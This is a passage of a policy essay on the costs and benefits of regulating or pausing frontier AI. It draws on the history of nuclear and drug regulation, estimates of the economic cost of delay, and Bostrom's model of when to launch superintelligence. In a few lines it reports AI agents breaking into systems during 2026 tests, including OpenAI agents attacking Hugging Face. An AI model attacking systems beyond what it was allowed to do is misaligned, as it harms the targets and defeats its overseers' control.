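The paper warns that the global figure "should not be interpreted literally", and there are strong reasons for that caution. It counts reactors when they start operating. A reactor that opened in 1985 was usually ordered more than a decade earlier, so the growth before Chernobyl reflects decisions from the 1960s and early 1970s. American utilities had placed their last order eight years before the disaster, so it is very hard to blame Chernobyl for 173 missing American reactors. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as just one factor in the industry's troubles.

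The calculation also seems to multiply the number of reactors by the benefit per plant. American plants have about 1.7 reactors each, so correcting this alone would reduce the estimate from 141 million life-years to roughly 80 million.

An older study suggests that even the corrected figure is too high. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that the nuclear power generated worldwide between 1971 and 2009 had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution, or some 18 million life-years at ten years per death. The 389 missing reactors would have made up a fleet of about the same size, but Makarin and colleagues' figure for them is 17 times as large. Newer research on fine particles might justify some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

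Studies of the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan are more reliable because they concern working reactors that governments shut down, so researchers don't have to guess whether a utility would have built them. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data on German power plants to estimate what would have happened if Germany had not closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Makarin and colleagues report that the closures cost between three and eight billion euros a year. Most of that cost was the harm from dirtier air, and an early version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

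Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that after Japan shut its nuclear reactors, electricity prices rose, people heated their homes less, and at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. It is difficult to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the tsunami, as this estimate requires, but the mechanism is plausible.

A United Nations group estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. If both figures are roughly right, Germany's closures caused that many deaths in about four years. Estimates of Chernobyl's deaths across all of Europe are higher, and neither study shows how likely the closed reactors were to have an accident. Even so, closing them very probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

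Makarin and colleagues also point out that countries ran their old reactors for longer because they built fewer new ones, and older designs have more accidents. A safety rule can therefore increase danger if it mainly blocks newer versions of a technology.

### Proof that a medicine works

Two disasters shaped American drug law. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* recounts that 105 people died in 1937 after taking elixir sulfanilamide, an antibiotic that a Tennessee company had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object in time, the company could sell the drug.

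The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it properly. But the 1938 law barely regulated experimental use. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 American doctors, and that ten deformed babies were born to mothers who took them.

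The 1962 law required companies to prove efficacy, meaning that a drug does what its maker claims, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It also gave the FDA control over human trials and removed the deadline. Before 1962 companies could sell a new drug unless officials objected, but the law made them wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence differ in much the same way.

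The paperwork grew enormously. One company submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. To test whether the law caused the drop, Peltzman predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. His model explained the changes before 1962 well, and it predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards.

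Peltzman concluded that consumers had wasted little money on useless drugs before 1962, so the law could save them little by keeping such drugs off the market. He reasoned that doctors and patients learn from experience, so sales of a useless drug should fall after a few years. But sales of drugs from before 1962 held up almost as well as sales of later ones. He valued the useful drugs by how much more people would have paid for them than they did. He estimated that, on balance, the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

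That was $250 million to $500 million, or less than 0.05 percent of the American economy in 1970. But the sum mostly leaves out lost lives. Peltzman admitted that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, the ones that matter most. Preventing heart attacks, or keeping a drug as harmful as thalidomide off the market, is worth far more than the drug's share of prescriptions would indicate. He examined those cases separately and still thought the law did more harm than good, though Seidman calls that part of the analysis highly speculative.

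The strongest evidence for the law comes from drugs already on sale when it passed. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how 180 specialists helped the FDA assess more than 3,400 drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. By the early 1970s the agency had classed about 600 as ineffective. Doctors had kept prescribing many of these for years, which weakens an argument that relies on doctors to notice when a drug doesn't work.

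Peltzman's own figures support this. Using the American Medical Association's reviews, he judged 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 to be of doubtful value or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 later drugs. The poorly rated drugs lost market share at 12.9 percent a year, but at that rate they would still have about two thirds of it after three years. A patient who takes a useless drug for a serious illness loses the money spent on it and may also miss a treatment that would have worked.

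This weakens Peltzman's conclusion but doesn't reverse it, because even if a fifth of the missing drugs were poor, the rest were not. The FDA replied in 1973 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. That would be decisive if true, but importance is a matter of judgement, and the agency was judging its own record.

Britain is a useful comparison because it had thalidomide too, and responded at first with a voluntary safety review. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many from 1966 to 1971. A University of Rochester team, writing in the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, studied nine areas of medicine up to 1979 and found that three to four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States.

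Only some of those drugs helped people. When a Senate committee pressed Peltzman in 1973 to name valuable drugs that Americans were missing, he mentioned practolol, a British heart medicine. Its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it had damaged patients' eyes, in some cases blinding them.

### What faster approval did

Some critics fear that an AI pause would never end because officials are rarely blamed for delay, and they can cite the FDA as an example. One of its commissioners said in the 1970s that he could find no congressional hearing about a failure to approve a drug. Seidman reports that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one suspicious official could block them.

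Congress and the FDA have since relaxed the process considerably while keeping the requirement to prove efficacy. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees, use the money to hire more reviewers, and work to deadlines. Typical review times fell from nearly two years to about one by the end of the decade. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* covers 1980 to 2022 and finds that more than half of approved products used at least one special designation or faster route.

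Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 life-years by making drugs available sooner. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 life-years, so by these estimates the faster access did more good than harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

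The faster approval routes that accept weaker evidence are harder to defend. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced deposits in the brain, against the view of its advisers, who doubted that it helped patients. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

The 1992 law is the more useful precedent for AI. Much of the delay in approving drugs had come from a shortage of staff, so Congress could shorten it without requiring less proof. A mandatory review of frontier models, run on the federal testing center's present budget, would likewise cause delays that have nothing to do with safety.

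### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear power | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to stricter rules | Court rulings and safety concerns in the 1970s, then Three Mile Island | Poisonings in 1937, thalidomide in 1961–62 | The 2026 hacking incidents led to bills, but no federal statute by early December |
| Concentration of the industry | Four main reactor makers, many utilities | Many companies, with research later concentrated in large ones | A few leading developers |
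| Visible harm | No identifiable deaths at Three Mile Island | Deaths in 1937, deformed babies | Break-ins, with no known injuries |
| Influence of foreign rivals | Small | Small | Large |
| Later relaxation | Simpler licensing from 1992, further reform in 2024 | Faster routes, mostly since the 1980s | Commerce lifted its June export controls after 18 days |

The drug case is harder to explain if industry money settles these disputes. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had spent years attacking drug prices, but his bill lacked enough support in the Senate. Then thalidomide became front-page news in the summer of 1962. According to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress passed a heavily revised version of the bill that October, without most of the provisions on price competition. The drug companies protected their prices but could not stop the efficacy rule.

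The nuclear industry had powerful opponents in coal and gas companies, which stood to gain from fewer reactors because utilities could switch to their fuels. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with congressional votes against nuclear power, though the donors may partly have been rewarding members who were changing their minds anyway. AI developers have no rival industry of that size, and their customers have no obvious substitute.

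The biggest difference between regulating medicines and regulating AI is foreign competition. The FDA's rule applies to every company that sells medicines in the United States, so a Swiss firm can't gain an advantage in the American market by avoiding it. American drug companies have remained among the leaders in their industry under one of the world's strictest systems. A rule on selling AI models would work the same way, but a rule on training them would bind only developers the United States could enforce it against. The argument that regulation would help China compete is therefore much stronger against a halt to training than against required testing before release.

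Strict rules can hurt small companies even when they apply equally to all companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that tighter regulation had raised the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. Frontier AI developers are already large, so the effect on small companies would matter mainly if compute thresholds fell far enough to cover them.

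### Do early rules prevent a harsher reaction?

People who want AI to develop quickly sometimes have a reason to support safety rules now. Without rules, a serious accident is more likely. After one, frightened voters will demand action, and legislators will write a law in weeks that may last for decades. With a modest rule today, companies would accept a small burden to avoid a much larger one later. The rule would also give the public an agency to trust when something goes wrong.

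Neither history supports this argument very well. After thalidomide, the country with the stronger early rule reacted first and more strictly. The United States already had a drug safety law, which Kelsey used to block the drug, and Congress tightened the rules anyway. West Germany, where thalidomide was invented, had far weaker rules and thousands of victims, but it did not pass a law requiring full approval of new medicines until 1976.

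In 1962, Congress had a bill ready that would require companies to prove their drugs worked. Kefauver wanted this requirement because he thought companies were overcharging for useless drugs, and he won the votes because of the thalidomide disaster. But thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement would not have stopped it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". That is too harsh on the efficacy rule, which followed years of hearings, but the remedy did not match the accident. If an AI accident creates similar support for legislation, Congress may well pass whichever bill is most nearly ready.

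Reactors were already among the most heavily regulated machines in the United States before the accident at Three Mile Island. The containment building held and nobody nearby is known to have died, but regulators still imposed expensive new requirements. The early rules may have prevented a worse outcome, since the country kept most of its working reactors and a deadly accident might have closed them. But the rules did not persuade the public that the system had worked. It probably didn't help that the same commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974.

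The insurance argument also applies only to accidents at home, because good rules in one country cannot protect its industry from an accident abroad. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and by 1990 Italy had shut down all its reactors, none of which used the Soviet design.

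## What a year's delay would cost the economy

Restricting frontier AI can impose three quite different costs, and people who argue about "the cost of regulation" often mix them up.

Compliance cost is what companies spend to obey a rule. If five frontier developers each had to hire 200 lawyers, testers and auditors at $500,000 a year each, the total would be $500 million a year, or about 0.0015 percent of American output. Binding duties like those in California and Illinois mainly impose this cost.

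Delay cost is the output people give up because a better model arrives later than it would have.

Loss of use is the output people give up when they can no longer use a model they already have. Anthropic's customers suffered this loss in June, when the company switched off two models. Customers of a single company can mostly switch to a rival, but the loss could be large if every model were switched off. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from a November 2024 survey that generative AI could be raising American productivity by 1.1 percent, which would be worth about $1 billion a day.

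The cost of a frontier pause would come mainly from delaying the benefits of new models, because companies could keep selling their existing models and customers could keep finding new uses for them. Under the Sanders bill, customers might also lose the use of existing models, if the bill's definitions turned out to cover them.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose AI will eventually raise yearly output, Y, by a share G, and that the gain builds up steadily over T years and then stays. A delay of d years moves the whole line to the right. The economy reaches each level of gain d years late, so the gap between the two lines is a parallelogram of height G × Y and width d:

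loss = G × Y × d

T makes no difference at this stage, because a slower build-up only spreads the same loss over more years.

According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), output in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter, bringing Y to about $33 trillion. A one-year delay then costs about $0.33 trillion if G is 1 percent and $5 trillion if G is 15 percent.

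Much of that loss falls years from now, and economists usually give future money less weight. With a discount rate of r per year, weighting the gap at each moment by e^(−rt) and adding it all up gives:

loss = G × Y × [(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)] × [(1 − e^(−rd)) / r]

With r = 5 percent, T = 10 and d = 1, the two brackets are 0.787 and 0.975, and their product is about 0.77. The losses fall to $0.25 trillion and $3.8 trillion.

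This formula holds Y constant. If the economy would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, the gap grows with it, which has the same effect as cutting the discount rate to 3 percent. The multiplier is then 0.85 instead of 0.77.

A more important assumption is that a one-year pause delays everything by one year. Critics such as Nora Belrose fear a sudden jump in ability after a pause, which would recover some of the lost time. If developers made up the lost ground over the two years after a one-year pause, the undiscounted loss would be only 15 percent of G × Y. A larger jump would mean a smaller loss from the delay, so critics cannot consistently predict both a large jump and the full cost of delay.

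The formula also leaves out some costs. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Pausing AI development would be a mistake. Congress shouldn’t meddle* (2023) warned that a pause would squander the American lead and that the country had to learn by doing. The concern about learning applies little to a frontier pause, since people would keep learning from existing models. But if foreign developers overtook American ones, the country could lose profits for much longer than the pause lasted.

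A pause might also reduce investment immediately. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), expects growth to rely increasingly on a boom in capital spending driven partly by AI. The direct effect on GDP would be smaller than the cut in spending, because the United States imports much of the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) makes this point about 2025. If developers cancelled $200 billion of spending and half of it would have gone on imports, GDP would fall by $100 billion, or 0.3 percent, before any knock-on effects. Some of the workers and materials would then go into building other things.

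### Why estimates of the gain differ so much

A Cato Institute essay calls the cost of stifling AI "incalculable," but it also gives estimates of AI's economic gain, which range from 1 to 2 percent of GDP over a decade to as much as 15 percent. Most of that range comes from a few assumptions.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in 2024. He multiplied four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect (19.9 percent), the share of those that would be profitable to automate within ten years (about 23 percent), the saving in labor costs on each task (27 percent) and labor's share of total costs (57 percent). This gave a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent. Allowing for extra investment, he expected GDP to rise by 0.93 to 1.56 percent over ten years, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. His figure for savings came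 from early studies of call centers and writing tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used the same formula with newer evidence. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks, each with one of thirteen models or with none. Those with a model earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, mostly because they finished faster. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by a further 8 percent. Projecting this trend five years ahead gave a productivity boost of 175 percent. Merali also assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI on every task it could affect, and estimated a gain of about 20 percent.

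That is about 28 times Acemoglu's 0.7 percent. Removing his limit on profitable automation multiplies the result by about four, and the larger boost multiplies it by more than six. However, part of that second increase looks like a mistake, because the formula calls for a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 36 percent of the original time, a saving of 64 percent. Using 64 percent in the formula gives a gain of about 7 percent.

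Other economists start from the history of earlier technologies. A survey table in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate that AI will add 0.68 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, that is roughly 7 to 14 percent. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) lists other estimates, including a 1.5 percent gain by 2035 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and a 15 percent rise in labor productivity from Goldman Sachs.

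| Estimate | Gain over about ten years | Cost of delaying all of it by one year | The same, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.93–1.56% | $0.3–0.5 trillion | $0.2–0.4 trillion |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5% | $0.5 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Merali, with cost savings in the formula | 7% | $2.4 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 7–14% | $2.3–4.6 trillion | $1.8–3.5 trillion |
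| Goldman Sachs (2025) | 15% | $5.0 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
| Merali, as published | 20% | $6.6 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

None of these estimates assumes that AI will transform research itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it will, and has suggested that the economy could be growing by 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. The formula does not work in this case because the gain never levels off. If output grew by 30 percent a year instead of 2 percent for ten years, a one-year delay in the start of that growth would leave output about $98 trillion lower in the tenth year, or three times the size of today's economy.

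Economists who doubt this usually point to bottlenecks. Suppose a house takes four months to design and eight to build. If AI cuts the design time to nothing, the project still takes eight months. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews growth models that apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In one from 2017, AI could in principle make growth explode by generating ideas without people, but the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". They are a good reason to doubt that 30 percent growth will arrive by 2030, but a less persuasive one over several decades, because better robots might eventually do the building too.

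### How much of the gain needs better models

The gain that a pause would delay is hard to find in the statistics so far. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Since then, the difference has added up to nearly 5 percent of output. But this faster growth began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of it.

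AI may explain very little of the recent growth in productivity. Phil Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, and which rose just 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026. The measure is volatile, so a single year is weak evidence against the higher estimates, but it doesn't support them.

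BEA's figures show that profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, but the total includes the companies that sell chips and computing power, so it doesn't show whether their customers are earning more.

Workplace studies suggest that employers could get much more out of the models they already have. For a study published in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations and matched their answers to official pay records. About 47 percent used chatbots when their employer did not encourage it, and 83 percent when it did. Users saved around 3 percent of their working time, but the study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

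Merali's experiment supports the same conclusion. The strongest models working alone scored as high as 6 out of 7, but people using those models scored about 4.3, no better than people using weak ones. They apparently edited good answers into average ones, a problem that a better model would not fix.

A frontier pause would delay only the gains from future models, which are part of Merali's estimate. The published formula gives a total gain of 20 percent, or about 9 percent with no further progress, so existing models account for a little under half. With cost savings in the formula, existing models account for 5 of the 7 percentage points, or about 70 percent, and future models add roughly 2 percent of output. A one-year pause would then cost about $0.7 trillion, or a little over $0.5 trillion after discounting, which is about $1,600 for each American. Under the published formula, it would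 cost $2.7 trillion after discounting.

These figures could be too low because the participants used chatbots with few tools on tasks that took less than an hour, whereas newer agents can work for much longer. AI might also speed up research, which the formula doesn't include. But the figures could be too high because companies now have better models than most of the thirteen in the experiment, so more of the gain is already available.

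The cost also depends on the kind of restriction. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly improvement to larger training runs and most of the rest to better algorithms, though the estimate for larger runs is imprecise. A rule that capped the size of training runs but allowed other research would therefore delay only around half of the future gain.

### The $600 billion claim

The most widely quoted figure in Washington is about state AI laws, not a pause in frontier development. The trade group CCIA expects preempting those laws to improve the federal budget by $600 billion: $561 billion in extra tax revenue through 2035 and $39 billion in cheaper contracts.

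CCIA bases its tax figure on Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. It adds up the extra output in each year until then and multiplies by 17.3 percent, the usual ratio of federal revenue to GDP. It then attributes the whole amount to preemption, though Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI. That attribution would be right only if AI added nothing to output while states regulated it, and CCIA itself claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly" without a federal law. If preemption raised the gain by a tenth, the extra revenue would be $56 billion over ten years.

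The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects AI to raise productivity even if states remain free to regulate it. Its February projections were based on the laws in place in December 2025, when states had that freedom. They included a boost from generative AI of 0.1 percentage point to annual productivity growth, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. Over a decade that is about 1 percent, or two thirds of the gain that CCIA makes conditional on preemption.

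For the smaller figure, CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption would raise adoption by 20 percent, then multiplies the two to get a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts. This calculation is correct only if an extra 20 percent of all the contractors' workers take up AI. If 40 percent already use it and their number rises by a fifth, another 8 percent of the workforce takes it up, and the saving is about $16 billion. The government would save that much only if contractors passed on the full amount.

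Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion. That figure was too low in one respect, because CCIA treated a yearly boost to growth as if it did not accumulate. The estimate more than doubled in six months with no comparable change in state law, so it mostly reflects CCIA's choice of method. Broadband Breakfast also notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

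Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a similar projection for Colorado. The Common Sense Institute, a business-oriented research group, expected the state's original AI law to cost it 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That loss would be 1.3 percent of Colorado's annual output of about $550 billion, roughly the same percentage that Acemoglu expects AI to add in total. Legislators replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection.

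### What other rules did to innovation

Economists have better evidence from rules that did take effect. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones, and estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent. These effects are large, but the law was partly intended to make companies collect less data.

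The GDPR applies to an app with one developer as well as to Google. The frontier laws exempt nearly everyone, so the app study is weak evidence about their effects and is more relevant to a law like Colorado's original one. But similar harm could follow if compute thresholds stayed fixed while ordinary companies began to train models above them.

France provides a cleaner test, because many of its labor rules apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were less likely to respond to new demand by inventing something, since growth would bring them under the rules. They calculated that the rules acted like a 2.5 percent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5 to 6 percent. Most of the lost inventions were minor improvements.

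A frontier developer has much less reason to stay small, because its product is valuable for being better than its rivals', and it would hardly give that up to avoid an annual audit. Still, the French result shows why compliance spending can understate the cost of a rule. If duties slowed frontier progress by 5 percent, developers would need about ten and a half years to do ten years' work. Assuming better models are worth 2 percent of output, the loss would be roughly $170 billion before discounting, hundreds of times the yearly compliance bill in the example above. There is no evidence yet that duties have slowed any developer by that much.

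### What a delay could save

Ordinary accidents and breaches would not justify a general pause on economic grounds. The White House estimated that NotPetya, Russia's 2017 cyberattack on Ukraine, did $10 billion in damage worldwide. A one-year pause that cost $0.5 trillion would have to prevent about 50 attacks of that size to break even. A rule requiring developers to contain their agents during tests is much easier to justify, since it costs far less and directly targets the failures of summer 2026.

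Rarer disasters change the result. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $7.6 trillion in lost output, not counting deaths and illness. To pay for itself, the same pause would have to reduce the chance of a disaster on that scale by about 7 percentage points. If the pause cost $2.7 trillion, it would have to reduce the chance by 36 points, which is hard to believe. Lives lost and the possibility of extinction could matter more than any of these sums.

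Delay could also reduce what layoffs cost workers. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found that men who lost stable jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent. For a million workers on $60,000 a year, that is $84 billion at the lower unemployment rate and $168 billion at the higher one. Spreading layoffs out so that fewer people look for work at once could therefore save a lot. A pause that only moved the same layoffs to the following year would save very little, and might do harm if there were a recession that year.

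Likewise, if developers and officials learn nothing during a pause, the danger of accidents returns when it ends, and the main benefit is a year's postponement. In the formula, a month of delay costs about the same whenever it falls, but in a model from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), pausing for a month early in a period of rapid progress reduces the risk of catastrophe more than pausing for a month later in that period.

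## What delay would cost in lives, and what risk would justify it

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If better AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths. But if the same AI might kill everyone, a delay could save lives, as long as people used the time to make it safer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these two dangers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He concludes that people alive today would probably live longer on average if superintelligence arrived fairly soon, even at a substantial risk of extinction. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation.

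His calculation is based on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but the loss of later generations does not make it worse.

### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's today. At that constant risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

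If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the assumed medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Curing every cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy, which would justify a risk of at most 7 percent.

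The argument still holds if the 1,400-year figure is doubtful. If there is only a 5 percent chance of that outcome and superintelligence otherwise adds nothing, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 108 years, and the risk threshold is still 63 percent. Doubts about the medicine therefore weaken the argument less than one might expect, but only for someone willing to risk an ordinary life for a small chance of an extremely long one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

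The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of 44 percent.

### How long to wait

Governments and companies can also launch later, so Bostrom adds a waiting time, t. While people wait, they die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Safety research meanwhile reduces the risk of catastrophe, which starts at p₀, by a constant fraction g each year. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g), and life expectancy is:

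E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years. The best waiting time is the one that makes E(t) as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, launching immediately is best. The waiting times in the table come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

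| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Stop waiting at a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 97% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
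| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The longest delays before launch are justified when safety research progresses at an intermediate pace. If progress is slow, waiting achieves little, which favors an early launch. Very fast progress also favors a fairly early launch because researchers soon finish most of the work.

A remaining risk of 19 percent is surprisingly high for an optimal launch. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would lower life expectancy by as much as the reduced risk would raise it.

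Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent. With that starting risk, waiting is worthwhile in Bostrom's basic model only if research reduces the risk by more than 37 percent a year.

The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching now becomes the best choice again. Congress cannot use the model to decide how long a pause should last, because its answer shifts by decades with these assumptions.

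### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once researchers can study the finished system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away, and research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that.

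With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for just under four months once the system is ready. If developers could have the system immediately instead of in five years, building it now and then pausing for 1.3 years would be even better. Bostrom therefore advises developing the system quickly and slowing down before deploying it.

This favors holding back a finished system over an immediate halt like the one in the Sanders bill. But that advice depends on the finished system being reasonably safe to study. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a pause before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

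It is also unclear who would impose the late pause. A leading company could use its lead over competitors to test its system, but Bostrom thinks any such lead is currently only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement among rivals or a government order.

He also worries about government orders. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

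### The certain death of 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic applied this to a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people, selected at random, and gives the survivors 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy is the same as if the launch had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, so the simple model treats the two launches as equally good.

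Nearly everyone would call the first launch monstrous. Yet the second seems worse, if anything, because the first leaves about 250 million people who could rebuild and have children.

Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The first reply is fair, but in making it he concedes that a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch. His more cautious models have the same problem. In the one that allows for discounting, better lives and aversion to risk, a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year lead to a launch at a risk of 20.6 percent, which is equivalent in expected deaths to killing 1.7 billion people.

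In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though this is a guess, if a believable one.

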